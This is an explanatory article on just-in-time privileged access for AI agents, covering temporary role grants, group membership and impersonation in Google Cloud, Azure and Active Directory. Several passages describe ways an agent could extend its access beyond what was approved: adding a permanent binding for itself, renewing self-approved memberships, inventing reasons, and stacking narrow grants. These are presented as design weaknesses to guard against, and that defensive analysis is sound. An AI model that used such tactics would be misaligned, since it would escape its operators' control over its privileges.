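# Just-in-time privileged access for AI systems: temporary permissions, group membership and impersonation

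## What privileged access is and how it can be made temporary

Just-in-time privileged access is a computer security practice in which a person, program or AI agent receives powerful rights over a system only when a task needs them, and loses them when the task ends. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also calls it temporary elevated access, and treats it as a way to request, approve and track the use of a permission for one task and a stated period. The idea predates cloud computing. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives two examples, the Unix command sudo and the User Account Control prompt in Windows, which both let a user apply administrator rights for the duration of one privileged task.

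Both the engineers who build and run AI systems and the AI agents themselves can need privileged access. Engineers need it to deploy a model, change the settings of the service that answers queries, or open the store that holds the training data. Microsoft's training module *Understand identity architecture for AI workloads* covers who can deploy, invoke and manage such systems in the company's Azure cloud, and Microsoft's guidance on securing generative AI recommends just-in-time administrator roles. The controls that companies already use for administrators fit these engineers fairly well, because they are administrators of a computer system. An AI agent that needs access to other systems is a harder case, because the software itself requests the privilege and then uses it. Agents, as Microsoft (2026) puts it, "plan, chain actions across systems, and invoke tools", and no one person approves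 every step.

An AI agent might maintain a company's data pipelines, the programs that copy records each night from the sales and shipping systems into the tables that analysts use. The cloud provider issues the agent its own account, called an agent identity, so that the logs record its actions separately from those of the engineers responsible for it. The agent can read the pipelines' logs and the tables' column names and types at any hour. One night a load fails because a supplier has changed the format of a field. To repair the damage, the agent has to change one production table and rewrite its rows, which takes 20 minutes, but its everyday permissions don't allow this.

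According to Microsoft, teams tend to give an agent a broad reading role at the start because it is quick. When the job grows to include repairs, they add wider access than the repairs require and never revisit it. Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity and its small everyday role stable, and putting a time limit on the extra rights.

### How a cloud service decides a request

Where a time limit can go depends on how the cloud service decides whether to carry out a request. The request comes from a principal, which can be a person, a service account (an account that software uses) or an agent identity. In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, which makes it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". The service first authenticates the principal by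 checking a token or other proof of its identity.

Next the service collects the principal's roles. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as reading a table's description or updating its rows. In Google Cloud, administrators can grant permissions only through roles. They do this by adding a role binding, which pairs a role with a principal, to a resource's access policy. Resources inherit the policies of whatever contains them, so a binding on a project, Google's container for related resources, applies to everything inside the project. Finding out who can rewrite the production table therefore requires reading the policies of the table and of the project, folders and organisation above it.

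An administrator can also assign a role to a group, which gives the role to every member. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* explains that when one Azure group is inside another, members of the inner group also get the outer group's roles. Google's groups can include service accounts as well as people, according to Google Cloud's *IAM principals*, so software can get roles this way too.

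According to Microsoft, a caller to Azure first obtains a token that lists its groups and sends it with the request. Azure then gathers all the role bindings (which Microsoft calls role assignments) and deny rules for the resource. If a deny rule applies to the request, Azure rejects it. Otherwise, Azure keeps the bindings that name the caller or one of its groups and looks for the requested action among their permissions. If it finds the action, it checks any conditions on the binding before allowing the request. Microsoft's directory service, Entra ID, either looks up the caller's current roles or reads them from the token, depending on the circumstances, according to Microsoft. A token can be older than the latest role change.

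AWS arranges its policies differently but produces much the same result. By default, it refuses every request except those from the account's root user. A policy must explicitly allow the action, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* also describes the permissions boundary, an upper limit that administrators can set. A user with a boundary can generally do only what both the boundary and the user's own policies allow.

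A temporary role adds to the permissions the principal already has, but it does not override a deny rule. If the company has denied all agents the right to alter production tables, the pipeline agent cannot alter one even with a valid writing role. The check covers only rules and permissions, not the purpose of an action, so an agent with write access for half an hour can use it to repair the table or to ruin it.

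### Privileged, standing and eligible

Privileged access is access that lets someone change, delete or expose important systems or data, or change who has access. Rewriting a production table is one example. The US General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022) lists common signs of a privileged user, including the ability to reset passwords, create accounts, change other people's rights, alter data, and start or stop processes in the cloud. It counts machine identities as well as people, and it includes managers who approve access requests. Including these managers is right, because someone who can grant a privilege has nearly as much power as someone who holds it.

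Least privilege is the rule that each principal should have only the access its tasks require. The *least privilege* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, extends the rule to processes that act on behalf of users, which describes many agents. In *What is just-in-time access?*, written for IBM, which sells access-management products, Badman and Kosinski (2026) argue that the rule is as much about time as about scope, or how much a principal can reach. Most people read it as a rule about scope.

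A company that ignores the time half has standing privilege, which is privileged access that a principal holds at all times, whether or not it is in use. Suppose the pipeline agent has to rewrite a table once a month, and the job takes 20 minutes. A permanent writing role would give it that right for all 43,200 minutes of a 30-day month. For the rest of the month, anyone who steals the agent's credentials, or steers it with instructions hidden in a log, can rewrite the table too.

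It is harder to establish how often attackers get that far. Badman and Kosinski report that 32% of the incidents IBM's response team handled in the previous year involved the abuse of valid accounts. That figure includes both ordinary and privileged accounts, so it is good evidence that account theft is common but weak evidence about idle privileges. The case for removing idle privileges rests mostly on the arithmetic above. Followed to its conclusion, that argument leads to zero standing privilege, the goal that no principal holds privileged access between tasks, though an organisation may not be able to reach it fully.

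Eligibility replaces the standing role. It is the lasting right to request or activate a privilege that one does not yet hold. According to Microsoft, assigning someone to an administrator role used to make them a permanent administrator, always active in the role. Its Privileged Identity Management service added the eligible administrator. A user with an active assignment can use the role at once, while a user with an eligible assignment must first pass a second authentication check, give a business reason, or obtain approval. The eligible principal receives the privilege on activation. An administrator can also put dates on the eligibility itself, so that a contractor, for example, can activate a role only during a three-month engagement.

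An activated role gives the same access as a permanent one. Making a role eligible instead of permanent therefore shortens the time a user has access but doesn't, by itself, reduce what they can do with it. If the role is too broad, it still gives the user too much access while it is active.

### From request to log

Saltzer and Schroeder called a rule that people must follow before they get access a "prescript", and valued it as "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Today a provisioning service, which receives requests and adds or removes access, administers these rules. Products differ in detail, but most follow the same cycle. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* documents a full version of it.

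The cycle starts when an administrator records which principals may request access, which roles they may request, the maximum duration, whether they must give a reason, and who must approve. Google calls this record an entitlement and allows agent identities as requesters. On the night of the failure, the pipeline agent requests the writing role on one table for half an hour, which leaves some margin, and gives the failed load as its reason. Google lets a requester ask for fewer roles and resources than the entitlement permits, which suits a small job like this one.

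The provisioning service then verifies the requester's identity and checks the request against the rules. Badman and Kosinski explain that a person typically goes through multifactor authentication, while software presents a cryptographic proof such as a signed token or a certificate. A service account's request is an automatic call, with the reason and duration set by a policy written in advance. An agent can compose its own reason for each request, so it falls somewhere between a person and a service account.

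The service can then decide routine requests by policy and send sensitive ones to a person. Google Cloud allows two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each, and drops a request that nobody answers within 24 hours. Companies also keep a separate emergency route to privileged access for when normal approval is too slow or has failed. Badman and Kosinski want heavy logging, a tight time limit and real-time alerts on that route so that it does not become a permanent back door.

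Once the request is approved, the provisioning service activates the privilege by changing something the access decision relies on, so that a check that previously failed now succeeds. This may not happen immediately, because a change to an access rule takes time to reach every part of a large cloud, which engineers call propagation delay. After that, each of the agent's calls to the database goes through the ordinary access decision, which now includes one more role.

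The privilege ends when its time runs out, or earlier if someone ends it. Microsoft's *Secure agent access with JIT and workload identity*, a training unit, applies the cycle to an agent that is eligible for a role over sensitive data. The agent requests activation through a programming interface, a designated approver approves or denies the request, and, if approved, the role stays active for one to four hours. For the table repair, even a one-hour window would leave the agent with 40 minutes of privilege it doesn't need. Google Cloud lets requesters end a grant as soon as the task is complete, which would avoid this excess if the agent did so every time.

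Microsoft argues that under this arrangement an attacker who has completely compromised an agent must still get past a human approver to reach the most critical data. This is true between activations, but during an activation the access has already been approved, and the attacker can use it until it expires. Approval also gives little protection if the approver cannot tell the attacker's request from the agent's usual ones.

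The last part is the log, which consists of two records. The provisioning service records who requested access, why, who approved it, and when it began and ended. Google Cloud deletes the grant 30 days after it ends but keeps these events in its audit logs for longer. The database records what the agent did, if its owners have turned on logging. Microsoft recommends logging enough detail to connect the two records: the agent's identity, the role, the resource, the action, any person on whose behalf the agent acted, and an identifier that links each step to the next. Without these details, an investigator could see that something rewrote the table at 3:10 but not know who authorized it.

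### Where the time limit can go

The agent's request succeeds only if the identity it acts as has a role binding that covers the table, either directly or through a group. The provisioning service can withhold one part of this arrangement and supply it for only half an hour, so that the agent has access just for that time. The three mechanisms differ in which part is temporary. It can be the role binding, the group membership, or the agent's permission to impersonate another identity.

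In a temporary permission grant, the service uses a role binding to give the role directly to the agent for a limited time. In temporary group membership, a group already holds the role permanently, and the service adds the agent to the group and later removes the agent. In temporary impersonation, another account already holds the role, and the agent may act as that account for a limited time, usually with a session credential, a short-lived token or key that proves access until it expires.

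| Mechanism | What changes for the table repair | What stays in place between repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary permission grant | The agent receives the writing role itself | The agent's eligibility |
| Temporary group membership | The agent joins a group of table writers | The agent's eligibility, the group and the group's role |
| Temporary impersonation | The agent acts as a service account that can write to the table | The agent's eligibility, the service account and the account's role |

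Google Cloud offers temporary permissions, temporary group membership and impersonation as ways to manage temporary elevated access. BeyondTrust, which sells such tools, lists the same three methods in *What is Just-in-Time Access?* Other systems create a privileged account for a single task and delete it afterwards, or keep an administrator account disabled until somebody needs it. Badman and Kosinski use a different classification, with a separate category for shared accounts whose passwords are kept in a vault. The vault releases a password for one session and then changes it. This can be classed as a form of impersonation, since the user temporarily acts as an account that already had the privilege.

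The choice of link affects how much access the agent gets. With a direct grant, the provisioning service can fit the role and the resource to each request. An agent that joins a group or impersonates a service account gets all the permissions that the group or account already has. If the company's group of table writers can write to 400 tables, the agent that joins it to repair one table can write to all 400 until its membership ends.

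## Temporary permission grants

A temporary permission grant binds a role to a principal for a set time without changing the principal's identity. The pipeline agent signs in under its own identity before, during and after the repair. Its attempt to change the production table fails at 3:00 but succeeds at 3:10, after a role binding that names the agent takes effect. Another attempt at 3:40 would fail because the binding has expired by then. The database log records each change under the agent's own name, so an investigator does not have to work out which user of a shared account made it.

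The role covers everything that runs under that identity, including work unrelated to the repair. If a company runs six copies of the pipeline agent under one agent identity, all six can write to the table while one of them repairs it. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* describes the same problem with human users. A company can require users to activate a role from a company-managed device, but once the role is active, they can use it from any other device or session.

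### What an entitlement contains

Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager keeps the administrator's rules in an entitlement, and records each request against it, with its outcome, as a grant.

An administrator can place an entitlement on a project, folder or organisation. According to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, each entitlement can have up to 30 roles and 20 requesters, and its maximum duration can be set from 30 minutes to seven days. A group can be one of the requesters, in which case any member can request the role, but only the member that asked receives it.

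Each role in the entitlement can have a condition, a short logical expression that must be true for the role to take effect. In one of Google's sample entitlements, a storage administrator role works only from eight in the morning. Other conditions restrict a role to certain resources. These matter more for the table repair because Privileged Access Manager has no entitlements for single tables or storage buckets, so a condition is the only way to limit a grant to part of a project.

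The service accepts the basic roles Admin, Writer and Reader, but not the old Owner, Editor and Viewer roles. Google Cloud advises against including service agent roles, which exist for Google's own internal services, in an entitlement. Their permissions can change without notice, so the entitlement could come to grant more access without an administrator editing it.

Agent identities can request grants, and Google Cloud recommends that companies let agents and service accounts "self-elevate" for automated tasks instead of giving them permanent roles. According to Google Cloud, a requester named in the entitlement needs no special permission to ask, so the pipeline agent's everyday role can stay as small as before. But an administrator has to give the provisioning service's account a role for managing these elevations and exempt that account from the company's deny policies, which leaves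 one very powerful account with standing privilege.

Where the administrator requires a reason, the service accepts any text without validating it, according to Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager.v1*. An agent can always write a plausible reason, so the requirement does little to stop it, though the reason may help whoever reads the log later.

### How a grant narrows the entitlement

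A requester can ask for less time, fewer roles and fewer resources than the entitlement allows. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* documents a limit of five resource filters per request, each of which gives either a resource's exact name or the beginning of a name. Exact names are safer because a filter for names that begin with "shipments" would also match a table called "shipments_payments".

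Narrowing by role and resource is still in preview and available only to customers with the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center, Google's security monitoring product. For everyone else, a grant includes all the roles in the entitlement, so the administrator has to narrow access beforehand by writing more entitlements. In *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one administrator describes keeping separate entitlements for each project for this reason, and notes that the stable version of the API does not yet include the new feature. This approach is workable for projects, but the company's 400 production tables would require 400 entitlements, and most administrators would probably write one broad entitlement instead.

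Even where narrowing is available, it limits each grant but not their combined scope. Google Cloud lets one user hold ten open grants against an entitlement at once if their scopes differ, so an agent that requests one table at a time could gain access to ten. Administrators should judge how much damage a compromised agent could do by the whole entitlement, because the agent can request anything in it. Requiring approval helps only if the approver notices that the requests are adding up.

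The rule against identical scopes also prevents the agent from getting a second, identical grant while the first is active. The agent should therefore request a reasonable amount of extra time at the start in case the repair overruns. For planned work, such as the monthly rewrite, it can schedule a grant up to seven days ahead.

### The table repair as a grant

In simplified form, the entitlement for the pipeline agent might look like this:

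```
ENTITLEMENT  repair-delivery-tables
  placed on         project "warehouse"
  requester         agent identity "pipeline-agent"
  role              table-repairer
                    (custom role: read rows, update rows, change columns)
  condition         resource is a table in dataset "deliveries"
  maximum duration  30 minutes
  reason            mandatory
  approver          the data engineer on call
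```

When the nightly load fails, the agent sends a request against it:

```
GRANT REQUEST  against repair-delivery-tables
  role       table-repairer
  resource   exactly the table "deliveries/shipments"
  duration   30 minutes
  reason     "Load failed at 02:51. Supplier changed the date format."
```

The engineer approves at 3:05. Privileged Access Manager then edits the project's access policy, adding a role binding with a time condition:

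```
ROLE BINDING  in the access policy of project "warehouse"
  principal  pipeline-agent
  role       table-repairer
  condition  resource is the table "deliveries/shipments"
             AND the time is before 03:35
```

The database's ordinary access check now allows the agent's updates. At 3:35 the condition becomes false and the service deletes the binding, restoring the previous policy.

The condition has to fit the way the agent does the repair. Some databases treat starting a query as an action on the project, which a condition naming only the table does not cover, so the agent's everyday role should include permission to start queries. The agent also could not write a corrected copy of the table beside the old one and then swap the two, because the copy would be a different resource. An administrator who discovers this during the repair will be tempted to widen the condition to the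 whole dataset, so it is better to try the repair on a test table first.

An agent that calls the service also has to handle lost replies. If a request times out, the agent can resend it with the same identification number, and for at least an hour the service will ignore any duplicates, according to Google Cloud. The agent should then check the grant's status and start only when the grant is active, since a request can also be denied, expire or fail to activate.

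The agent finishes at about 3:27. It can then withdraw the grant with one call, as Google Cloud's *Withdraw grants* explains, ending its access eight minutes early. The company should build that call into the program that runs the agent, so that it happens even after a failure and doesn't depend on the agent. An administrator with the right permission can also revoke a grant. This matters in an incident, because changes to an entitlement's roles or duration apply only to future grants. If an administrator suspects the agent and removes the role from its entitlement, the agent can't get the role for its next repair, but it keeps the current grant until the grant expires or someone revokes it.

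### Writing the time condition by hand

An administrator can write the same kind of binding without a provisioning service, and the access check works the same way. Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* lists date and time conditions as available for role bindings across all Google Cloud services. The security company Native publishes an example that gives an analyst access to one production storage bucket until an expiry date. The condition requires that the resource's name begin with the bucket's name and that the current time be earlier than the expiry date.

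If the agent has no entitlement to request, someone has to edit the access policy when the agent needs access, even at night, and that person needs permission to change who has access to the project. The policy has no field for approval or for the requester's reason, so a company that wants either must build its own process.

A hand-written binding stops working when it expires, but it stays in the policy. Policies have a maximum size, so Google Cloud recommends removing expired bindings periodically. An agent that needed access for one repair a night would leave 365 expired bindings in a year. They also make the policy harder to read, since a reviewer has to check the date on each binding to find the few that still work. Google also describes an open-source application, Just-In-Time Access, which writes the time conditions on request, requires a reason, and replaces the user's existing conditional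 binding each time instead of adding another.

Deny rules are harder to work around. According to Google Cloud's *Deny policies*, their conditions can test only resource tags, which are labels that administrators attach to resources, and not the time. If the company denies every software identity the right to alter production tables, no administrator can add an exception for the pipeline agent that lasts until 3:35. Privileged Access Manager can't create that exception either, because it adds and removes role bindings but doesn't change deny policies.

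The company could make the agent a permanent exception to the deny rule. The agent would still need a role before it could write. But if someone later gave it a permanent writing role by mistake, the deny rule would no longer block its writes. The company could also write the rule to skip tables with a certain tag, then tag the table during the repair. That would lift the rule on that table for every identity the rule covers, and someone would have to remember to remove the tag. The permanent exception is probably the better option for one well-understood agent.

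### Activating a role in Azure

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management does much the same thing for Azure roles. *Activate my Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* explains that the service adds an active assignment when a user activates a role and removes it when the time runs out. An administrator can also create an active assignment that has start and end dates and needs no activation. This is the nearest Azure equivalent of a hand-written time condition, and it suits planned maintenance better than an unexpected failure.

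| | Grant in Google Cloud | Role activation in Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Range for the maximum duration | 30 minutes to 7 days | 1 to 24 hours |
| Choosing a smaller resource | Up to five filters, by name or start of name (preview) | Any narrower scope inside the eligible one |
| Choosing a smaller role | Some of the entitlement's roles (preview) | A role whose permissions are a subset of the eligible role's (preview) |
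| Ending early | When the task is complete | Only after the first five minutes |
| Agent identities as requesters | Yes | In preview, with an E7 licence for each agent |

The two clouds also attach their rules to different things. Each Google entitlement lists who can request it, so a company can write one that gives an agent a role for half an hour with approval, and another that gives engineers the same role for four hours without approval. In Azure, the activation rules belong to a role on a particular resource and apply to every assignment of that role there, so an eligible agent and an eligible engineer get the same maximum duration and approval requirement. To hold the agent to stricter terms, the company would have to create a separate role for it. Lower levels do not inherit the rules either, so a strict setting on a subscription, a large container for Azure resources, has no effect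 on activations of a role assigned to a resource group inside it.

Azure lets users activate a smaller role than the one they are eligible for, which is useful when a job needs less access than expected. A user eligible for Contributor, which allows changes to resources, can activate Reader, which only allows viewing them. Contributor's approval rule and time limit still apply, so users have less incentive to request the smaller role because it does not get them in any faster.

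In May 2026, Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* still excluded applications and other software identities from eligible assignments, on the grounds that they cannot perform the activation steps. By December 2026, Microsoft was previewing a feature that lets an agent identity activate an eligible Azure role through the API. The agent's request specifies the agent, the role, the eligibility, a reason and a duration, which is ten minutes in Microsoft's example. The role is not active until the status is "Provisioned", so the agent has to wait after submitting the request.

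For the table repair, the harder part in Azure is limiting the role to one table. The smallest scope for a role is a resource, and a table is usually only part of one. A condition could narrow the role further, but according to Microsoft's *Assign Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management*, in 2024 the service allowed conditions on only three roles, all for data in blob storage, Azure's store for files. If the company keeps its tables as files there, with a separate container for each table, a condition can confine the agent to the right container. If the table is in an ordinary database, an Azure role would probably cover the whole database while it was active.

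Companies don't have to use activation for their agents, so an administrator can still hastily assign the kind of permanent, overly broad role that Microsoft warns about. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports no restriction on the Azure roles that an administrator can assign to an agent identity. Even Owner was available, which lets its holder give others access.

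### Broad roles, coarse services and overwritten bindings

A time limit does not narrow a broad role, and cloud providers' predefined roles usually grant more access than a small task needs. In a sample record from Google Cloud's *View grants in Privileged Access Manager*, a user requests the storage administrator role on an entire project for an hour to rename a file. The approver denies the request, but only because someone has already fixed the problem.

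Temporary access to an agent's tools can also be too broad. Many agents reach cloud services through servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to call outside software. SecurityBrief US reported in July 2026 that Google's predefined role for using these servers covers all of them in a project unless an administrator adds a condition. An agent given this role for ten minutes to use one database tool would have access to every tool server in the project during that time. A custom role or a condition solves this, but someone has to write it and keep it up to date.

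Conditions work only on services that support them. Google Cloud supports Privileged Access Manager only for services that allow fine-grained access through its central permission system, because the product uses conditions to make access temporary. Services also differ in which condition attributes they support. If a database checks callers against its own list of users rather than the cloud's access policy, a temporary role binding has no effect on what those users can do inside it.

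Conditions are also easy to get wrong. A sample grant from Google Cloud uses a logical "and" to require that a resource's name equal that of a certain storage bucket and begin with the path for virtual machines. No name can do both, so the grant as printed would show as active but permit nothing. That is the safe way to fail, but an agent whose writes are refused under an active grant may request a wider one, and a tired approver may agree.

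Configuration tools can also remove a temporary grant while the agent is still using it. Many companies describe their cloud set-up in files and use a tool such as Terraform to make the cloud match them. Some of the tool's settings for access policies are authoritative, meaning that they replace the existing policy with the one in the file. Pulumi's *Manage GCP Tag Value IAM Policies*, written for a similar tool, lists three options for one kind of resource: replacing the entire policy, managing all the members of one role, or adding a single member. The agent's temporary binding is not in the file, so an authoritative run at 3:15 deletes it, and the agent loses access with the table perhaps half rewritten. Google Cloud therefore advises Terraform users to choose the non-authoritative settings, which leave bindings from other sources alone.

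An edit can also make access last too long. Suppose the repair is running late at 3:30, so an engineer deletes the time condition from the agent's binding in the access policy. Privileged Access Manager treats this as an outside modification. According to Google Cloud, when such a grant ends, the service removes only the bindings that nobody has modified. The agent therefore keeps its writing role after 3:35 as a standing privilege. The service checks for outside changes every five minutes and permanently marks any grant where it finds one. Google Cloud says the mark means that the service "no longer has any certainty on the access a user has". The service may miss a change that someone makes and reverses between two checks. Companies should alert a person whenever a grant is marked.

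The engineer in this example already had permission to edit the policy. If a temporary role includes the same permission, its holder can get around the time limit. An agent with such a role for ten minutes could add a second, permanent binding for itself, and nothing would prompt the provisioning service to remove a binding it had not created. Entitlements that an agent can request should not include roles that can change access policies. If an agent's job includes giving access to others, an administrator can at least attach a condition that limits which roles it may grant, as Google demonstrated in the examples SecurityBrief US described.

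## Temporary group membership

With temporary group membership, the pipeline agent gets the writing role by joining a group, perhaps called table-writers, that holds the role permanently. The provisioning service adds the agent to the group at 3:05, the agent repairs the table, and the service removes the agent at 3:35. The agent keeps its own identity throughout, as it does with a direct grant.

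The project's access policy stays the same before, during and after the repair. Expired bindings therefore don't build up in the policy, and an authoritative Terraform run at 3:15 leaves the group's binding in place because it is already in the configuration file. But the policy no longer shows who had access. To explain why the agent's write succeeded at 3:10, an investigator has to find out who was in the group then. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using Google groups* recommends logging every membership change, with the reason and the approver, and sending these records to the same place as the company's other cloud logs. An administrator has to set this up.

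### How many assignments a group saves

Groups are attractive mainly because they take less work to administer. If ten engineers each need four roles on three projects, assigning the roles directly takes 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 entries. With a group, an administrator makes 12 role assignments and adds ten members, for a total of 22 entries. In general, for n principals, r roles and p projects, direct assignment takes n × r × p entries and a group takes r × p + n.

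| | Direct assignments | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers, four roles, three projects | 120 | 12 assignments and 10 memberships |
| An eleventh engineer joins | 12 more | 1 more |
| All ten engineers need a fifth role on each project | 30 more | 3 more |
| One agent alone, four roles, three projects | 12 | 12 assignments and 1 membership |

The saving grows with the number of people who need the same access, and there is none for a single agent. It is also smaller with a modern provisioning service than the table suggests. In Google's Privileged Access Manager, three entitlements, one for each project, could cover all ten engineers and all four roles. But each engineer would have to make three requests, and the service would create 12 role bindings to grant the access and delete them to revoke it. With a group, each engineer needs only one request and one membership. Microsoft's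 *Plan and configure Privileged Access Groups* gives the example of Office administrators who need four different administrator roles to investigate incidents each day.

### Eligible members in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's *Privileged Identity Management (PIM) for Groups* explains that users can be eligible for group membership as well as for a role, with similar activation rules. According to Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management*, the service adds the user to the group within seconds of activation and removes them within seconds when the activation ends.

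A group can give access to systems that Azure roles don't control in detail, including SQL databases and third-party applications. For the table repair, a database administrator can give a group the right to write to a single table, and the agent would get only that right by joining.

Entra also allows the reverse arrangement, in which users are permanent members of a group that is eligible for a role, and each user activates the role temporarily when needed. Microsoft recommends this for Exchange and SharePoint administrators, because role permissions gained by joining a group can take a long time to take effect in those services.

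One group can be an eligible member of another. Suppose a company's 30 data engineers are active members of a group that is eligible to join a second group, table-writers. When one engineer activates the membership, only that engineer joins table-writers. The company can therefore make the whole team eligible with one entry without giving everyone access at once.

Some applications keep their own copy of a group's membership. When a user activates a membership, Entra sends the change to the application and creates an account there if the user has none. Microsoft recommends two groups for such an application. Every user is an active member of the first group, which grants few or no privileges. The second group has eligible members and grants the privileged role.

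The change reaches the application in two to ten minutes for the first five users who activate within ten seconds. Any others wait for the next synchronisation, which runs every 40 minutes. People will rarely exceed this limit, but software easily could. If a supplier's new format breaks 20 loads at once and 20 agents activate their memberships in the same second, 15 must wait. A half-hour membership could expire before the application records it.

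### Expiring memberships and JIT Groups on Google Cloud

Google's groups have a simpler feature that lets an administrator set an expiry time on a membership, after which Google removes the member automatically. It became generally available for both users and service accounts in February 2021, according to Google Workspace's *Group membership expiration now generally available* (2021). Google Cloud's *Managing membership expirations* adds that only ordinary membership can expire, so the company can't use this feature to make someone an owner or manager for a limited time. Google emails every owner of the group 72 hours before a membership expires, or immediately if the membership is shorter than that. With one repair a night, each owner would get 365 of these emails a year and would probably soon ignore them.

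JIT Groups, an open-source application by Johannes Passing, adds a way to request and approve membership, which the expiry feature lacks. It grew out of JIT Access, the tool for direct grants that Passing introduced in *Enabling just-in-time access to Google Cloud resources* (2022).

*JIT Groups, or what's next for the JIT Access project* (Passing, 2024) explains why the project changed approach. Google had begun to preview Privileged Access Manager, which did much the same job as JIT Access without customers having to run it themselves. Passing turned to the wider problem of managing both ordinary and privileged access. Over time, people collect rights they no longer need, and colleagues in the same job end up with different ones. A group can represent a job and combine its roles across several projects, and if every membership expires, people lose the access they don't renew. Passing also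 changed approach because JIT Access stored eligibility in the conditions of access policies, which could not express detailed rules about who may join, who approves and for how long. These reasons don't show that groups are safer than direct grants for a single privileged task, and Passing presents JIT Groups as a complement to Privileged Access Manager.

A JIT Groups policy sets out all of these rules in one file. Google Cloud's *Concepts*, part of the project's documentation, has an example for server administrators, which in simplified form looks like this:

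```
GROUP  Prod-Server-Admins
  Ann         can join and approve her own request
  Ben         can join if someone else approves
  managers    can approve other people's requests but not join
  membership  1 to 24 hours, chosen by the person joining
  roles       3 on sample-project-1
              2 on sample-project-2
```

The first time someone joins, the application creates the group, assigns it the five roles and adds the person with an expiry time. Ben can choose how long to be a member but not which roles he gets. If he needs to restart one server in the second project, he still gets all five roles, and with them the right to manage the servers in both projects.

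A policy can also require a reason in a set format, which in one of Passing's examples is the word "SUPPORT", a hyphen and a number. That condition checks only the format, so an agent could meet it with an invented ticket number. Members can also keep extending their access before it expires, which weakens the time limit. An agent that can approve its own requests could stay in the group indefinitely by renewing a one-hour membership every hour.

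The open-source software index ecosyste.ms listed JIT Groups as active in May 2025, with its latest change on 16 May. Google publishes the code on GitHub, but according to its description, the project is not an officially supported Google product. Google Cloud nevertheless names it as a suitable tool in its current guidance on groups. A company that adopts it must run and update the application itself.

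### Expiring memberships in Active Directory

Active Directory, the directory that many companies run on their own Windows servers, has supported expiring group memberships since Windows Server 2016. Before then, according to Microsoft's *Raise the bastion forest functional level to use Active Directory PAM features*, a separate service removed members when their time ran out. Ries's *Previewing Server 2016 TP4* describes an older workaround: an administrator created a group that deleted itself after a set time, then added it to the permanent group. Now a single command adds a member with a time limit. Ries uses it to add a service account to the Domain Admins group, whose members control an entire domain, for a five-day security scan.

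The directory also shortens the time that a user's proof of login is valid. When a user signs in, a server called a domain controller issues a Kerberos ticket, a signed record that includes the user's groups. A ticket can last for hours, and if it outlasted a temporary membership, the user could keep using the group's access after the membership expired. Microsoft's *What's new in Active Directory Domain Services for Windows Server 2016* confirms that the domain controller limits the ticket's lifetime to the shortest time left in any of the user's temporary memberships. A user with 60 minutes left in one group and 15 in another gets a 15-minute ticket. Ries explains that when the user renews the ticket, the new one omits the expired group.

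An administrator has to enable the feature and can't disable it afterwards, as an adviser on Microsoft's question site confirmed in reply to SAGA's *JUst in time access for domain admin access* (2026). The usual graphical tools don't show how much time a membership has left, according to ADMIN Magazine, so an administrator using one can't tell a five-day member of Domain Admins from a permanent one. Expiring memberships don't require Microsoft's larger on-premises product for privileged access, which Microsoft no longer recommends as a starting point for directories connected to the internet.

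### How groups come to give too much access

A group's access can change after an administrator has made someone eligible to join it. Passing points out that people tend to reuse existing groups because creating a new one takes effort, particularly when it requires coordination with another team. Suppose the payroll team needs to write to the salary tables and gives table-writers that right instead of waiting for a new group. The pipeline agent can now change salaries whenever it joins, although nobody has edited its eligibility. The approver sees the same group name on the request as before. Google Cloud advises using each group for only one workload and making new groups so easy to create that nobody is tempted to reuse an old one.

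Nested groups can also let people avoid an approval rule. If table-writers requires approval but contains an on-call group that anyone can join, people can get the writing role without approval by joining the on-call group. Setting an expiry time on the on-call group's membership in table-writers doesn't prevent this, since people who join the on-call group later still have access until that time. Google Cloud advises companies not to put one access group inside another. Entra doesn't allow groups to be active members of its role-assignable groups, which are the only groups that can hold directory roles.

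A group's owner can add members without a request or an expiry time. In an ordinary Entra group, several kinds of administrator can do the same, including those who manage user accounts. Only the owner and the two most powerful kinds of administrator can manage a role-assignable group, so Microsoft recommends considering this type for any group that gives access to sensitive resources. A company can have at most 500 role-assignable groups, so creating one for each of the 400 production tables would use up most of that limit.

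Role-assignable groups also prevent lower-level administrators from changing the passwords of active members, but not those of eligible members. A dishonest helpdesk administrator could reset an eligible engineer's password, sign in as the engineer and activate the membership. Microsoft therefore recommends requiring approval for groups that give access to directory roles. A second authentication check would also help if the helpdesk can't reset it.

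Temporary ownership of a group in Entra can become permanent because Entra won't remove a group's last active owner. If an engineer activates ownership for an hour and the only permanent owner leaves the company during that time, Entra can't remove the engineer when the hour is up. It retries for up to 30 days and then stops, and the engineer remains an owner who can add anyone to the group. The company can avoid this by giving each group at least two permanent owners, although this increases standing privilege.

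Leaving a group can increase a person's access if a deny rule applies to the group. For example, a company might put all its contractors in a group and deny that group access to customer data. A contractor allowed to leave the group could escape the rule by leaving. Google Cloud recommends a setting that prevents members from leaving such groups. These memberships also shouldn't be set to expire, because the restriction would end when the membership did.

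### The table repair through a group

The pipeline agent needs to write to one table for 20 minutes to make the repair, or 20 table-minutes of access. A half-hour direct grant on that table gives it 30. If the agent instead joins table-writers for half an hour and the group can write to all 400 production tables, it gets 400 × 30 = 12,000 table-minutes, 600 times what it needs. Removing the agent from the group as soon as it finishes the repair would save a few minutes, but the agent would still have access to 399 unnecessary tables while it works. If engineers also belong to the group, the agent probably gets the right to delete tables as well, because some engineers need it.

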